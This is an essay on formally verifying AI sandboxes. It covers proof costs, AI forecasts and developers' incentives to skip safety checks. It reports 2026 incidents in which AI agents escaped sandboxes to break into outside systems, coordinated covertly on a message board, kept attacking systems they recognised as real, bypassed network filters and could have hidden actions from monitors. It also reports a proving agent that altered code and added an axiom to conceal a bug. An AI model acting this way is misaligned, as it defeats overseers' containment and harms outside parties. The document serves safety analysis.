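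A certificate needs to identify the instructions, control software and tools a model runs with, as well as its weights, because the same weights can behave very differently in another setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and control software. A certificate for the finished product would therefore be a poor guide to how the same weights behave in a research test.

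Most frontier developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders can't check a proof about them directly. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes a fingerprint c, calculated from the weights w and a secret random number r, and then proves this statement:

I know w, r and π such that hash(w, r) = c, and the proof checker accepts π as a proof that the network with weights w has property C

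This proof shows that the certificate belongs to the model with fingerprint c without revealing the weights. But making it takes far more computing than running the checker, because the developer has to encode every step of the check as equations. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, even encoding the fingerprint calculation is a huge job. The proof also doesn't show that this model answered a particular customer's question. Showing that would require attestation or a separate proof for each answer.

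### When the weights or tools change

Further training changes the weights, so the new version needs its own proof unless the original theorem covers a range of weights that includes the new ones.

The earlier network computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, so its output is at most 2. If training raises the weight on x1 in the first unit from 1 to 1.1, the maximum becomes 2.1, and a proof that the output is at most 2 no longer applies. But if each of the four weights inside the two ReLUs changes by at most 0.1, the output can't exceed 2.4. A single proof that the output is at most 3 can therefore cover all these updates, and the computer only has to check that the changes are small enough. For large networks, though, allowing the weights to vary would loosen bounds that are already too loose.

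A new tool can invalidate a proof even if the network doesn't change. Suppose an agent can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company. Proving that it never leaks a record is then easy. If someone gives it an email tool, the theorem no longer applies, even if the tool works perfectly. The certificate therefore has to list the agent's tools and permissions. In an emergency, engineers may have to choose between a version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a proof.

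### The July break-out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a third-party service that supplied software packages. The service had internet access so it could download those packages.

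The agents also communicated without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says there were about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes.

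Proving the sandbox software correct would not have prevented the break-out, because the flaws were in the package service. The network filter rule in the previous section would not have prevented it either. That rule requires every packet from the sandbox to go to an approved destination, and the package service was one.

The specification has to cover whole routes. Call a computer exposed if it runs the sandbox, or if an exposed computer is allowed to contact it. The requirement is then:

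no exposed computer is allowed to contact the internet

OpenAI's design broke this requirement because the sandbox could contact the package service, which made the service exposed, and the service could contact the internet. A simple program can check a list of permitted connections against the requirement. The check assumes that the AI can take over every exposed computer, so nobody has to prove that the package service is free of bugs. Only the components that enforce the list need a proof.

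Trying to prove this requirement could therefore have prevented the break-out, mainly because the attempt would have failed. OpenAI would have learned before the test that the design relied on the package service being secure, and could have supplied the packages from a copy with no outside connection. Repeating the check after each change would also have helped. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July after an outage, and the agents regained internet access the same day.

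The message board began with agents leaving notes where other agents could find them, which is possible in any shared storage, even if the software has no bugs. To prevent this, the specification would also have had to require noninterference between agents, which rules out storage that one agent can write to and another can read.

A simpler safeguard might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, after studying the incident.

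### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests used an environment run by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

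A proof that the filtering software worked would not have helped, because correct software can enforce the wrong settings. The specification would have had to cover the actual settings of the machines in the test and require that those machines be unable to reach anything outside the exercise. An attempt to prove this would have exposed the error, but so would a check that takes much less work. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A proof is worth the extra effort mainly when a network has too many possible routes for people to test.

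The error came from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and attestation might have prevented it. Irregular's machines could have sent Anthropic a signed fingerprint of their settings, and the test could have been set to start only if Anthropic had already checked those settings. Finding the problem afterwards was much harder. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

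Isolation would also have protected outsiders from the models' poor judgement, because a model on a machine with no route to the outside can't reach their systems, whether or not it can tell that they are real. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and still did not stop.

### A gap in the September filter

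On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes this to a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI had a safety case for the training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

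A formal proof would have had to derive the first assumption from the network's settings. A rule about web traffic alone would have missed the gap. The requirement about exposed computers would have caught it if the list of permitted connections included address lookups. If the engineers had left lookups off the list, the incident could still have happened despite a valid proof. One way to avoid such omissions is to block all traffic at the physical edge of the network and then add exceptions one by one. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this access.

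The monitoring did raise an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. An engineer could write a specification for this as well:

if an alert occurs at time t, no new tool call starts after t + 60 seconds unless a reviewer has cleared the alert

This is a rule for ordinary software, so people could prove it with existing methods. The rule would have shortened the incident but not prevented it, and it would be useless against an action the monitor misses.

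### Services outside the boundary

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents attack the training environment. It had removed many of the environment's outside connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. A proof about the sandbox alone would not have covered these services, even though they would all count as exposed.

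OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws its agents had found. In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had discovered a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A machine-checked proof that every action reaches the monitor would give outside reviewers stronger evidence than the company's word, if attestation also showed that the proof described the software in use.

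OpenAI now relies on several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July incident that developers should not depend on sandboxing alone, and describes a safety review before each stage at which a model gets wider access. In September the company proposed practices for the industry, including having test agents attack every service a model could reach during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, not deployment.

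Proof is also harder in deployment than in training. During training, OpenAI can give its models a stored copy of the web and forbid all contact with the live internet, a rule that is unusually easy to specify. An agent that books travel or answers email has to contact outside computers to do its job, so a list of permitted connections is not enough.

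## Estimating cost and time against the arrival of advanced AI

Building a sandbox with a proof takes time, and developers may not have much of it before advanced AI arrives. To estimate how much they need, one has to add up seven costs:

1. writing the specification
2. modelling the machine and its attackers
3. searching for the proof
4. the computing this uses
5. human review of whatever the proof checker cannot check
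6. upkeep after each change
7. lost performance, if the verified system is slower or does less than an ordinary one

Person-years are a poor guide to how long a proof will take, because 720 experts cannot finish a 60-person-year proof in a month. Writing specifications, in particular, requires a few people who understand the whole system.

### How proof effort grows

The best data on effort come from before AI agents could write proofs. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from the seL4 kernel proof and two other large projects. It found that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems,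 the research group behind seL4, reports that effort grew in proportion to proof length across nine projects, and that longer code tended to have longer specifications.

The square could come from having to prove that each operation preserves each fact that must always hold. For a kernel with 10 operations and 10 such facts about its memory, that takes 100 small proofs. With 20 of each, it takes 400.

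*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), an essay on misleading proof statistics, applies the rule to whole systems. SeKVM, a verified core for running virtual machines, has 1,700 lines of specification and 24,000 lines of proof. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long, so the rule predicts about 200,000 lines of proof, and the actual proof has 165,000. But for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, the rule predicts 16,000 lines, and the actual proof has 95,000. The rule gives a rough order of magnitude at best, and the essay warns that it is based on very few data points.

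Splitting a system into independent parts makes the proof shorter. Four equal parts each need a sixteenth of the original effort, so together they need a quarter. Someone must also prove that the parts work together. The essay argues that seL4 can hardly be split, because almost everything in it is connected, and that kernels said to be similar but simpler are slower or less general. Making a system easier to verify therefore sometimes reduces its performance.

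The problem has not gone away in newer work. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a proof about a program that translates other programs into machine code while they run. It began with 45 lines of proof for every line of C and ended with about 75, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations. (The final total covers two kinds of processor, which may explain part of the increase.)

If proof effort grows with the square of program size, reducing that effort by a factor of 100 would let the same amount of work cover a program only ten times as large. Linux has about 3,400 times as much code as seL4, so verifying all of it with the effort spent on seL4 would require reducing proof effort by a factor of about 12 million.

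### What cheap proof search has bought so far

The closest precedent for a verified AI sandbox is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its 6,657 lines in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The theorem covers several processor cores running at once, power failures, and a sandbox in which an unverified program can run without harming the kernel. The project took 0.56 person-years if both worked on nothing else. The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for slightly more code, excluding the work on its reusable tools.

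The theorem still does not prove two properties that an AI sandbox needs: that one program cannot leak information to another, and that the system keeps making progress.

The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. That probably understates the cost of the computing, because the subscriptions charged a flat rate for very heavy use. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of $0.9–1.8 million for seL4, based on 70,000 to 140,000 separate things to prove at $12.60 each, the average cost for one existing AI prover. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* puts the cost at a few dollars per line of code, though this varies widely between algorithms and models. At the cheap end, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a median of about a dollar and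 three minutes per proof on a benchmark. The verifier's makers sell verification, and they say they don't yet know how much of this carries over to customers' code.

A nearly complete proof can be worth very little. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, but the kernel's guarantee depends on all of them being proved. It is therefore worth paying for more effort to finish a proof. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole code projects and prove them correct, GPT-5.5 completed two projects at medium effort for $928. At its highest effort, it completed 27 for $2,865, reducing the cost per completed project from $464 to $106.

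Most of the human work on xv6 went into deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, averaging 26 words. When they gave an agent a goal they did not fully understand, it could spend days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They then threw the work away and wrote a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts. Late in the project, they found their theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty, because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether everything was finished.

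*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly reports that one person directed agents through 37 days of verification without reviewing any proofs. No incorrect proof got into the record, and the errors were in the statements and the design.

### An estimate for a 50,000-line sandbox

Suppose a developer wants to verify a sandbox with 50,000 lines of code, including its kernel, network filter and permission system. If the ratio of specification to code is the same as seL4's, the specification will have about 29,000 lines. The ratio is similar for xv6, whose main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions and on a published description of the processor.

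The table gives the work in person-years of 1,700 hours. The second column assumes people write the proof, and the third assumes agents do.

| Item | By hand | With agents | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 2 | 2 | Four months for 4,900 lines, as for seL4, scaled up |
| Modelling the machine and attackers | 1 | 1 | A guess |
| Finding the proof | 65–380 | 1 | By hand, seL4's 11 person-years scaled up; with agents, xv6's prompts scaled up, at two minutes each |
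| Reviewing the specification | 1.7 | 1.7 | Two experts each read every line, at 20 lines an hour |
| Total | 70–385 | About 6 | |
| Upkeep per year | 12 | Up to 0.4 | A tenth of the code changes each year |

The low figure for proof by hand applies if the sandbox splits into six parts, each the size of seL4, and joining them takes no work. The high figure applies if the sandbox is one inseparable program whose proof grows with the square of its size. A team of six would need between 12 and 64 years by hand, but about a year with agents. As a check, scaling up the whole xv6 project in proportion to code size gives 4.2 person-years, which is close to the estimate of six person-years with agents.

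The cost of computing is harder to estimate. At $3 a line it would be $150,000, but scaling the estimate for seL4 gives $4.5–9 million, or up to $45 million if the cost grows with the square of size. The six person-years of labour would cost about $1.5 million, assuming $250,000 each, so proof search may need almost no labour and still be the largest expense. Even so, proof by hand would cost $17–96 million in salaries and take far longer.

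The agent estimate is most sensitive to review speed. If experts review only 10 lines an hour, the total rises by 1.7 person-years. A developer could write a shorter specification to prove only that programs cannot escape, but also ruling out leaks through timing would require a much more detailed model of the processor.

Lost performance could cost more than the labour. If the developer spends $100 million a year on computing inside the sandbox and the verified version wastes 5% of it, the loss is $5 million a year, more than three times the one-off cost of the experts. The xv6 project can't be used to estimate this loss, because a teaching system doesn't have to be fast.

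The table estimates upkeep by hand at the rate of the most difficult change reported for seL4. For upkeep by agents, it assumes the worst case, in which every changed line alters the sandbox's specification. Most changes to xv6 were much easier than that. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for a new version of the code 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because an extra check in the new code altered the specification.

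A proof can also stop working even if the program doesn't change. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old proof that a newer version of the proving tool no longer accepted. Ochem, who works for the company that makes the tool, put off several days of repairs until an AI agent could do them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a 1979 argument that verification was bound to fail because nobody would spend years on a proof about software that might change. That argument is much weaker if an AI agent can repair a proof in an afternoon.

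### When might advanced AI arrive?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than 20 years, largely because they are about different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The company says it has already built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave probabilities for an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement.

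The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress partly from the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR measured a length of at least 16 hours for the best model it tested in March 2026, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so this extrapolation starts from an uncertain figure.

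For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, using a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, use less demanding definitions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
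|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's doubling time, April 2026 | AI completes half of year-long software tasks | Second half of 2028, by extrapolation |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, two academic-style tests and a video game | August 2028 |
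| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test and expert exams, programs well and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The institute's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. They may also be too late, since the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. OpenAI's date may be too early, because a company has reasons to set ambitious targets. The first three rows concern AI that can do research or long software projects, rather than nearly all expert work.

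If six experts started on the sandbox in January 2027 and agents wrote the proof, they would finish around the end of 2027, a few months before OpenAI's target. One serious mistake in the specification could use up that margin. A proof written by hand would be ready in 2038 at the earliest, in time only for the institute's dates. On these figures, a verified sandbox could be ready before an automated researcher arrives only if AI writes the proof.

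### What more AI labour would supply

A sandbox proof establishes a claim about software. The other three kinds of claim are further from being proved, and extra provers would help with some more than others.

| Claim | What exists | What is missing | Would more AI labour supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software is correct | Proofs of small kernels, compilers and cryptographic code | Proofs about timing and leaks, and for much larger systems | Most of the proofs; people would still have to review the specifications |
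| The network has a property | Proofs for small networks, and bounds for a language model on one prompt | A formula for honesty, and short proofs about large networks | Possibly, but a short proof may not exist |
| An action obeys a rule | Gatekeepers for simple machines, and a design for agents that use tools | Tests in real use, and rules for open-ended work | The proofs and much of the engineering, but not a rule that nobody can state |
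| The effect on the world is acceptable | Models of simple machines and some industrial processes | Reliable models of organisms, people and markets | Some of the modelling, but experiments and measurements take time |

### Less time, but more provers

People draw opposite conclusions from fast progress in AI. It leaves less time for verification, but it also supplies the workers who write the proofs. One can compare these effects by dividing the work into H, which still needs people or experiments, and P, which AI can speed up by a factor s:

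total work = H + P/s

The sandbox needs 4.7 person-years of work that faster proof search doesn't reduce (H) and at least 65 person-years of proof search (P). If AI makes proof search 10 times faster, the total falls from about 70 person-years to 11. The total is 5.4 person-years at 100 times faster and 4.8 at 1,000 times. Speedups beyond 100 times therefore reduce the total very little, even though further progress in AI can bring the arrival of advanced AI closer.

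For software, most of that speedup has arrived before the automated researcher, perhaps because an AI learning to write proofs can have each attempt checked immediately and reliably. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a system built on an older Gemini model solved nine of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Later in 2026, Metz reports, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the much harder Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes agents that translated a 7,654-page mathematical reference work into about 16 million lines of Lean. But the open problems and the reference work came with statements to prove, and someone would still have to write those statements for a new sandbox.

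AI may also reduce H. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked an agent to prove a specification they expected to be wrong, because the cases where the proof failed showed them what to fix. After one agent spent two days on a design without making progress, two other agents found deep flaws in the design within hours. Using agents this way helps people find mistakes that make a proof fail, but it helps less with the empty theorem about crashes, which an agent could prove easily.

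People may have to do very little of the work when something that already exists can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on verification into Lean and proved the translations faithful. A program generated the specification for each, since a translation only has to match its original. People spent about two days on six difficult statements, and the company estimates that verifying everything by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years. A developer could also require a faster network filter to behave exactly like an old one, but the old filter's rules may be wrong.

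For claims about effects on the world, H is mostly measurement and experiment, which faster proofs do not speed up. Progress in AI therefore mostly shortens the time left before advanced AI arrives, unless AI also finds ways to get the data sooner.

### When the prover is itself dangerous

An AI good enough at proving theorems to verify a sandbox may itself need to be kept in one. In 2024 a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper argued that a theorem-proving AI could be very powerful without having dangerous capabilities. That may still be possible, but most recent successes come from general-purpose models, which can also find and exploit flaws in software. In DeepMind's tests on open problems, the simplest agent, a language model with feedback from Lean, eventually solved every problem that the most elaborate system had solved. The researchers concluded that simple agents built on general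 models are replacing specialised provers.

A proof checker largely removes the risk of accepting a false proof from an untrusted AI prover, but the prover can also do harm while it works. A prover with internet access could attack other computers long before it submits a proof. A developer can run it on a machine without outside connections and accept only a proof file from it, but that machine then needs to be secure before the proof exists.

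The reply is also weaker if the AI designs the system in addition to writing the proof. Many designs can satisfy one specification, and a malicious AI could pick one that causes harm the specification doesn't rule out, or hide a message in the design's details. It is safer to settle the code and the specification first and ask the AI only for the proof. Even then, someone has to check that the AI hasn't changed either one. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify a routine that contained a bug, it changed the code and added an axiom that hid the problem.

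A developer may not need its most capable model to write proofs. In the VeriContest experiment, a cheaper model set to low effort proved the 50 hardest theorems. On xv6, weaker models handled well-defined proofs, while the strongest one planned large changes and assigned the work. Developers could therefore use models they can already contain to verify the sandbox for a more dangerous successor. They would have to start early, and people might have to do the planning that the weaker models can't.

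### The forecast of 2024

The same co-author wrote in 2024 that, with enough of a research push, guaranteed safe AI could plausibly arrive on a "moderately short time scale", and that existing techniques might be enough without any fundamental new insight. The forecast did not include a number of years, so no deadline has passed.

The forecast has held up best for the verifier. Within about two and a half years, two researchers with AI agents could prove an operating system correct in a few months. Progress on world models has been much slower, and there is still no public example of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier working together to control a real industrial system. The forecast also depended on the research push. ARIA's programme, the most direct attempt, changed course before it could test the whole approach, so the slow progress may reflect funding as much as feasibility.

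A better test would be a controller for a single factory or power network, with a world model that engineers have checked against measurements and a proof that the controller stays within its limits. AI agents could probably write that proof quickly now. The engineers would still need to collect the measurements, and they would have to wait for enough storms, equipment failures and other rare conditions to occur.

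## Working out whether developers will adopt the checks on their own

By the estimate above, a verified sandbox needs about six person-years of expert work and perhaps several million dollars of computing, which the leading AI companies could easily afford. They may still decide not to build one, because a developer that slows down to check its work can lose to one that doesn't. This is a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off if everyone took the precaution, but each expects to gain by skipping it.

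### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution makes winning less likely. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

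Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they are all equally careful, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. In exchange, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

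ε × s × e/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, they settle at s = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
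|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity usually increase the risk. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities. With that knowledge, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. Frontier developers are close to having this knowledge, since they can compare benchmark scores whenever someone releases a model.

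The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with a single finish line, and e = 1 means that a developer considers a competitor's success as bad as human extinction, which few developers would say they believe.

### Two developers and a prize of 100

A simpler game keeps the cost of a disaster separate from the cost of losing. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each either checks its system thoroughly or skips the checks. The risk of disaster is 1% if both check, 10% if one skips and 19% if both skip. Two developers that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, but a lone skipper wins 80% of the time. Nobody gets the prize if there is a disaster, and both developers pay for it. If a disaster costs each of them 100, a lone skipper can expect

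0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 62

The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | A disaster costs each developer 100 | A disaster costs each developer 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 48.5 each | 45.5 each |
| One skips | 62 for the skipper, 8 for the checker | 32 for the skipper, −22 for the checker |
| Both skip | 21.5 each | −35.5 each |

If a disaster means a loss of 100, each developer does 13.5 better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip and end up with 21.5 each, although they would get 48.5 each if both checked. At a loss of 400, checking is better by 13.5 whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. Checking becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 250.

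Each developer's choice depends on the losses it expects to bear itself. If a disaster would also cause losses of 10,000 to the rest of the world, a single developer that skips the checks raises the expected harm to outsiders from 100 to 1,000, but none of that harm reduces its own payoff. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe that destroys a thousand times its value may look no worse to its shareholders than bankruptcy.

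The two developers may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. If one expects a loss of 400 and the other expects a loss of 100, the first will run the checks and the second will skip them. The careful developer then faces the worst combination, a 10% risk of disaster and a small chance of the prize. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a similar result in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The preprint models a race between a leader and a laggard, and in one of its four scenarios the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as a greater loss, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

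### Making it pay to check

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made it expensive to sell unsafe drugs. People can therefore change the payoffs in a race. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in the game.

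| Factor | In the game | How verification might help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A greater chance that the rival checks | Each developer can see proof that the other's sandbox meets the specification |
| Shared upside | More than 48.5 when both check | Hospitals and banks buy AI they would otherwise avoid |
| Low exposure | More than 8 for a lone checker | Proofs take weeks, so the checker loses little time |
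| Low advantage | Less than 62 for a lone skipper | Customers and insurers demand the proof |
| Shared downside | Less than 21.5 when both skip | Failed proofs reveal how dangerous the current designs are |

The time proofs take has a large effect on this choice. If faster proofs reduce a lone skipper's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, its payoff falls from 62 to 44, and a lone checker's rises from 8 to 26. Checking is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even if the loss from a disaster is still only 100. This holds whenever a lone skipper's chance of winning is below 65%. AI provers that finish in weeks could therefore change both whether developers verify and how much they pay to do it.

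Trust makes no difference in the original game, because skipping is better by the same amount whatever the rival does. But suppose that when both developers check, extra customers bring each of them 20 more. If the rival checks, checking is now worth 68.5 and skipping 62, but a lone checker still gets only 8. A developer should check if it thinks its rival is more than 67.5% likely to check, and skip otherwise. Two developers who would both like to check might therefore skip because neither trusts the other to check.

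Askell and colleagues recommend openness about safety checks as a way to build this trust. A developer that knows its rival has done the checks has a reason to do them too. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but they studied information about rivals' capabilities, which gives a developer a reason to hurry. Most audits and published evaluations reveal some of both kinds of information. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a system meets a specification without revealing anything about how capable it is.

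Self-regulation has worked unevenly in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants for the industry, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. People generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful penalties.

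### What the game leaves out

Developers release models repeatedly, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose that each round has the same chance of being followed by another, and that each developer stops checking for good once it sees the other skip. A developer that skips then gains 13.5 once and loses 27, the difference between 48.5 and 21.5, in every later round. It does better by checking if the chance of another round is above one in three.

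This only works if the rival notices, and Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement to develop AI responsibly. Companies can also fail to do so without intending to. Formal verification helps because a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas two companies could argue for years about whether one had invested enough in safety. But the companies would still have to agree on the specification, and a company could verify one data centre and train a dangerous model in another.

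Repetition also helps less if progress becomes very fast. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has no reason to worry about later rounds, so the game becomes a single round again. But being first may be worth less than it is in the game. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

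The game also treats checking as all or nothing, includes only two companies, and uses invented risks. Nobody knows whether a verified sandbox would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 1% or only to 9%. If the risk were 9% when both companies check, a cost of 400 would no longer be nearly enough to make checking worthwhile.

### How much a delay costs

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top position for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. A developer that held back its best model for a six-month check would typically see the lead change three or four times. By Epoch AI's calculation, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model would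 be about 7 points behind when released. That is more than the 4.4-point difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were released four months apart.

Companies keep the lead for longer than these figures suggest, because the new leading model sometimes comes from the same company as the old one. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro took the lead from o3. Because the lead changes often, a company that falls behind can also recover. If the lead is worth only a few weeks of extra sales, losing it for six months is expensive but survivable. Losing it is much worse for a company that believes AI is about to speed up AI research, since a small lead could then grow into a large one.

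The length of the delay depends on what the developer has to verify. A proof about a network's weights can't start until training has fixed them, so it could hold up every release. A sandbox doesn't depend on the weights, so a developer can build it while training other models and use it for many later ones, with only a short proof repair after each change to the code. The six-month delay is therefore a reasonable objection to proofs about networks, but a weak reason not to verify the software around them.

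### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The race model predicts nearly the same rule, since a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If leads last about seven weeks, the new policy may rarely result in a pause.

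Yet several developers did pause later that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, and Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

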